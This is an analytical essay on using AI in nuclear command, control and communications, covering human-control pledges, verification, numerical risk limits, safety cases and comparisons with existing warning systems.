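By early 2025, four of the five major nuclear powers had made such statements and Russia had not, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025), which records a workshop held that February.

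These pledges concern who decides, and none sets an error rate for the information that person receives. Lin imagines a fully automated chain that turns satellite and radar data into a high-confidence recommendation to a national leader. The leader decides, so a human is technically in the loop, but the leader has nothing to compare the recommendation with. The American pledge goes further than the Biden–Xi statement by including actions that inform the president, but Lin still finds it unclear whether "the loop" includes the assessment of warning data. Even if it does, a command could comply by having an officer watch a screen.

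A country can also keep a pledge of human control while using AI to speed up decisions. In a March 2025 statement to the Senate, quoted by Hays, General Anthony Cotton of US Strategic Command repeated the American pledge and said his command would use AI to "enable and accelerate human decision-making". At the Federation of American Scientists' roundtable the following year, one panellist argued that slowness can be useful in a nuclear crisis, because diplomacy takes time and encourages restraint.

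Other countries cannot easily check whether a government keeps such a pledge. Lin doubts that treaty verification could work for AI, and concludes that any agreement to limit AI in nuclear command would be "fundamentally unverifiable". Satellites can observe missile silos and submarine construction, but AI runs on computers indoors. Even inspectors in the same room can't tell what a computer is doing without seeing its code, and a government could disguise the code's purpose.

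His argument is most convincing for AI that would help one side destroy the other's forces, for example by finding submarines, because each side could gain by cheating. A state gains much less by secretly keeping an unreliable warning system, since a false alarm endangers that state too. Governments can therefore improve their own warning systems without waiting for a treaty, although their rivals will have to trust that the systems have improved.

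### A limit borrowed from nuclear power

Saltini and Pan want governments to agree on a numerical limit for the risk of an accidental launch in nuclear command, and suggest keeping it below one in ten million a year. Their model is the American regulator of nuclear power stations, which used to rely mainly on prescribing safety equipment and later moved towards prescribing results. The regulator gives the example of a rule that requires a parachute to open above 5,000 feet but doesn't specify whether a rip cord or an automatic device opens it. In 1986 the regulator set a benchmark of less than one large release of radioactive material per million years of reactor operation.

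Such a limit would apply equally to neural networks, older software and people, and governments would not have to rewrite it whenever the technology changed. But it would be hard to show that a country meets it. The 66 years without a nuclear attack caused by a false alarm rule out only a risk above about 4.5% a year, which is 450,000 times the proposed limit. The event tree that Saltini and Pan recommend would divide the problem into smaller parts, but some of those parts are just as hard to measure. Suppose false data get past both the automatic checks and the officers once in 12,000 years. To meet the limit, national leaders would have to reject all but about one in 830 of the false alarms that reached them. To show this by the 3/*n* rule, testers would have to watch leaders reject about 2,500 convincing false alarms in a row.

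Saltini and Pan concede that governments may be unable to quantify the risk with confidence, or may find that even the lowest achievable risk is too high. They think trying would still be worthwhile, because it would show that promises of human control are inadequate. That seems right, but in that case the method would mainly show what is unknown, and officials could not use it to certify a system.

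A warning system needs a limit on missed attacks as well as on accidental launches, because a country could eliminate false alarms by switching the system off. Hays describes an American "always/never" rule that similarly covers both errors, under which nuclear weapons must always be usable when the president orders it and never otherwise.

### The use and the arsenal

Lin does not propose a figure. He argues that nobody can judge the risk of AI in nuclear command without considering the country's nuclear posture, which includes its forces, its plans and how it controls them. His example is a country that relies on missiles in fixed silos, which an enemy could destroy on the ground. That country may feel it has to launch on warning, before the attack arrives, and a false alarm could then start a war.

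Suppose a false alarm survives every technical check once in 1,000 years. Leaders who fear losing their missiles might launch in response to one such alarm in ten, which would mean an accidental war once in 10,000 years. Leaders whose forces could survive an attack might launch in response to one in 10,000, which would mean an accidental war once in ten million years. The second country would just meet Saltini and Pan's limit with the same software as the first. Lin takes no position on whether the United States should give up its silo-based missiles, but such a change could reduce the danger of a false alarm far more than a better classifier could.

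Lin also gives six criteria for judging whether a use of AI is less risky, which the table applies to three uses. Predictive maintenance is his own example of a low-stakes use, but most of the other answers in the table are judgements that an expert could dispute.

| Criterion | Predicting when a part will fail | Marking probable false tracks | Deciding whether an attack is under way |
|---|---|---|---|
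| Mistakes cost little | Usually | Only if operators still examine marked tracks | No |
| Companies do something similar | Yes | Partly | No |
| People have time to review the output | Yes | Minutes at most | Minutes at most |
| Someone can check the output against the truth | Yes | For ordinary launches | Not for a large attack |
| The system works without the AI | Yes | If operators stay in practice | If officers keep separate sensor displays |
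| Something limits the worst outcome | Routine inspections | Operators still see every track | Leaders can decide to wait |

Lin acknowledges that the criteria have no common scale and suggests that a use makes more sense the more of them it meets. Counting criteria is a reasonable way to choose where to start, but it could mislead, because a filter that hid tracks from operators might meet four or five of the six and still conceal a missile.

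The Federation of American Scientists' policy memo *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration* recommends separate tests for each use, partly because AI models can be "spiky", meaning very good at some tasks and unexpectedly bad at others. It warns against assuming that a general scheme for certifying AI will work for nuclear systems. Tests should include operators who are tired, distracted or under pressure, and should simulate attacks on the AI and its operators together. The memo proposes which parts of the Pentagon and the Department of Energy should write and run the tests. These tests would produce better evidence than Lin's criteria alone, but neither document sets a pass mark.

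### Writing the assumptions down

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated environment. In a safety case for the software that marks false tracks, engineers might claim that its marks cause operators to miss fewer than one real missile in 1,000. They could support this with a proof that the program never marks a track as false when its speed and altitude are within certain limits, a test on 3,000 recorded launches if the archive holds that many, and trials with operators. The safety case would also list the assumptions behind all this evidence and the people responsible for monitoring them.

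| Assumption | Who watches it | What would show that it had failed |
|---|---|---|
| New missiles resemble old ones in the features the software measures | Intelligence analysts | A foreign test flight with unfamiliar features |
| The satellite's measurements stay consistent | The warning squadron's engineers | Changed readings from known sources of heat |
| Operators examine marked tracks | An inspector from outside the squadron | Operators overlook test tracks that the inspector has planted |
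| No enemy can make a missile look like a false track | Nobody can watch this directly | Perhaps nothing, until an attack |

The analysts and engineers also need a way to stop the software. A safety case could let someone like the analyst who noticed the change at Minab suspend approval until the doubt is resolved. Its reviewers should be as independent as the Air Force's checkers, because a developer has little incentive to look for missing assumptions.

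Better record-keeping cannot solve the problem in the last row of the table. If intelligence analysts think there is a 5% chance that an enemy has found such a disguise, a cautious estimate of the failure rate in real attacks is also 5%, and the claim of one in 1,000 holds only in peacetime. An honest safety case could support using the software to reduce the operators' daily work, but not relying on its marks in a war.

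### Safer than the present system?

A good objection to all these standards is that a country that rejects an imperfect tool keeps its existing system, which is imperfect too. Older warning systems have reported the moon and a computer test as attacks. Operators get tired, and in Iraq Patriot crews shot down friendly aircraft. If operators miss one missile in 100 and a tool would miss one in 500, it makes little sense to reject the tool because nobody can show that it would miss fewer than one in 1,000. The older error rate also continues during any further testing. Lin notes that AI might resolve conflicting signals faster, which could leave leaders more time to think.

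A comparison can also be easier to make than an absolute claim. Engineers can run the new tool beside the operators on the same live data, without acting on its answers. They do not need to know the operational profile in advance, because the live data reflects it.

This works well for common errors but badly for rare ones. A month with 6,500 tracks is probably enough to show whether the tool removes more false alarms than the operators do. But suppose operators miss one real missile in 1,000 and the tool misses one in 2,000. American operators handle about 60 real events a year, so in fifty years they would miss about three and the tool would miss one or two. Those numbers are too small to show which is better, and the fifty years might not include a large attack.

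A tool can also make a system less safe while improving every part of it. Suppose two warning centres check each alarm separately, and each wrongly confirms one false alarm in 100. If their errors are independent, both confirm the same false alarm one time in 10,000. Now both adopt the same AI tool, which reduces each centre's errors to one in 500, but a tenth of the remaining errors come from a weakness in the tool that causes both centres to make the same mistake. Both now confirm about one false alarm in 4,900. Engineers who compared the tool with the operators at only one centre would find a fifth as many errors and recommend it, although the two centres would now jointly confirm false alarms twice as often.

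A fair comparison should also include changes that involve no AI. At the Federation of American Scientists' 2025 workshop, participants discussed using AI to give the president more time to decide. They pointed out that a country could also gain time by changing its doctrine so that it does not need to launch on warning, or by making simpler technical improvements. Some also feared that faster analysis would speed up the whole conflict and leave leaders with less time than before.

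The comparative argument therefore gives good support to a tool that adds information and leaves the existing checks in place, as long as operators keep using those checks. It gives much less support to a tool that replaces a check, because the benefit is easy to measure but the new shared weakness may not appear until a crisis.

### What a room of experts can establish

Thirty people from government, universities, think tanks and funding bodies attended the one-day 2025 workshop. The 2026 roundtable was about twice that size and also included people from industry. The Federation organised both events with the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from AI, and the institute paid for them.

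Participants in the 2025 meeting knew of no American guidance or metrics for judging proposals to add AI to nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). Some of them worked for the executive branch or Congress, so this is fairly good evidence that there was none. But the meeting was unclassified, and secret guidance may have existed. The participants also thought that much of the American system was too old to adopt AI quickly, which left time to write guidance. In January 2026 the Pentagon issued an AI strategy that, according to the Federation of American Scientists, is meant to accelerate adoption and treats it as a race.

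Both groups thought some supporting uses carried little risk and were much more worried about AI that advises on nuclear decisions. They seem to have differed on early warning, so a government asking about it could have received different advice each year. The account of the 2025 workshop lists early warning among the low-stakes uses, while participants in 2026 were more wary of it. Part of the difference may be in what they meant by AI, since the 2025 account refers to older software that follows written rules.

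Meetings like these are good for finding problems, because an officer can tell an engineer how a command post really works and the engineer can explain how a model fails. Participants' agreement about the size of a risk is weaker evidence, because most of them have probably read about the same few false alarms and none has seen AI operate during a nuclear attack. The 2026 account also does not report how many participants held each view.

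Organisers could learn more from the same people by asking each of them separately, before any discussion, how likely a particular assumption is to be false. For example, they could ask for the chance that an enemy can disguise a missile as a false track. If the answers ranged from 1% to 20%, the average would be a poor guide. The officials who approve the software would have to plan for 20% or explain publicly why they trusted the lower estimates.
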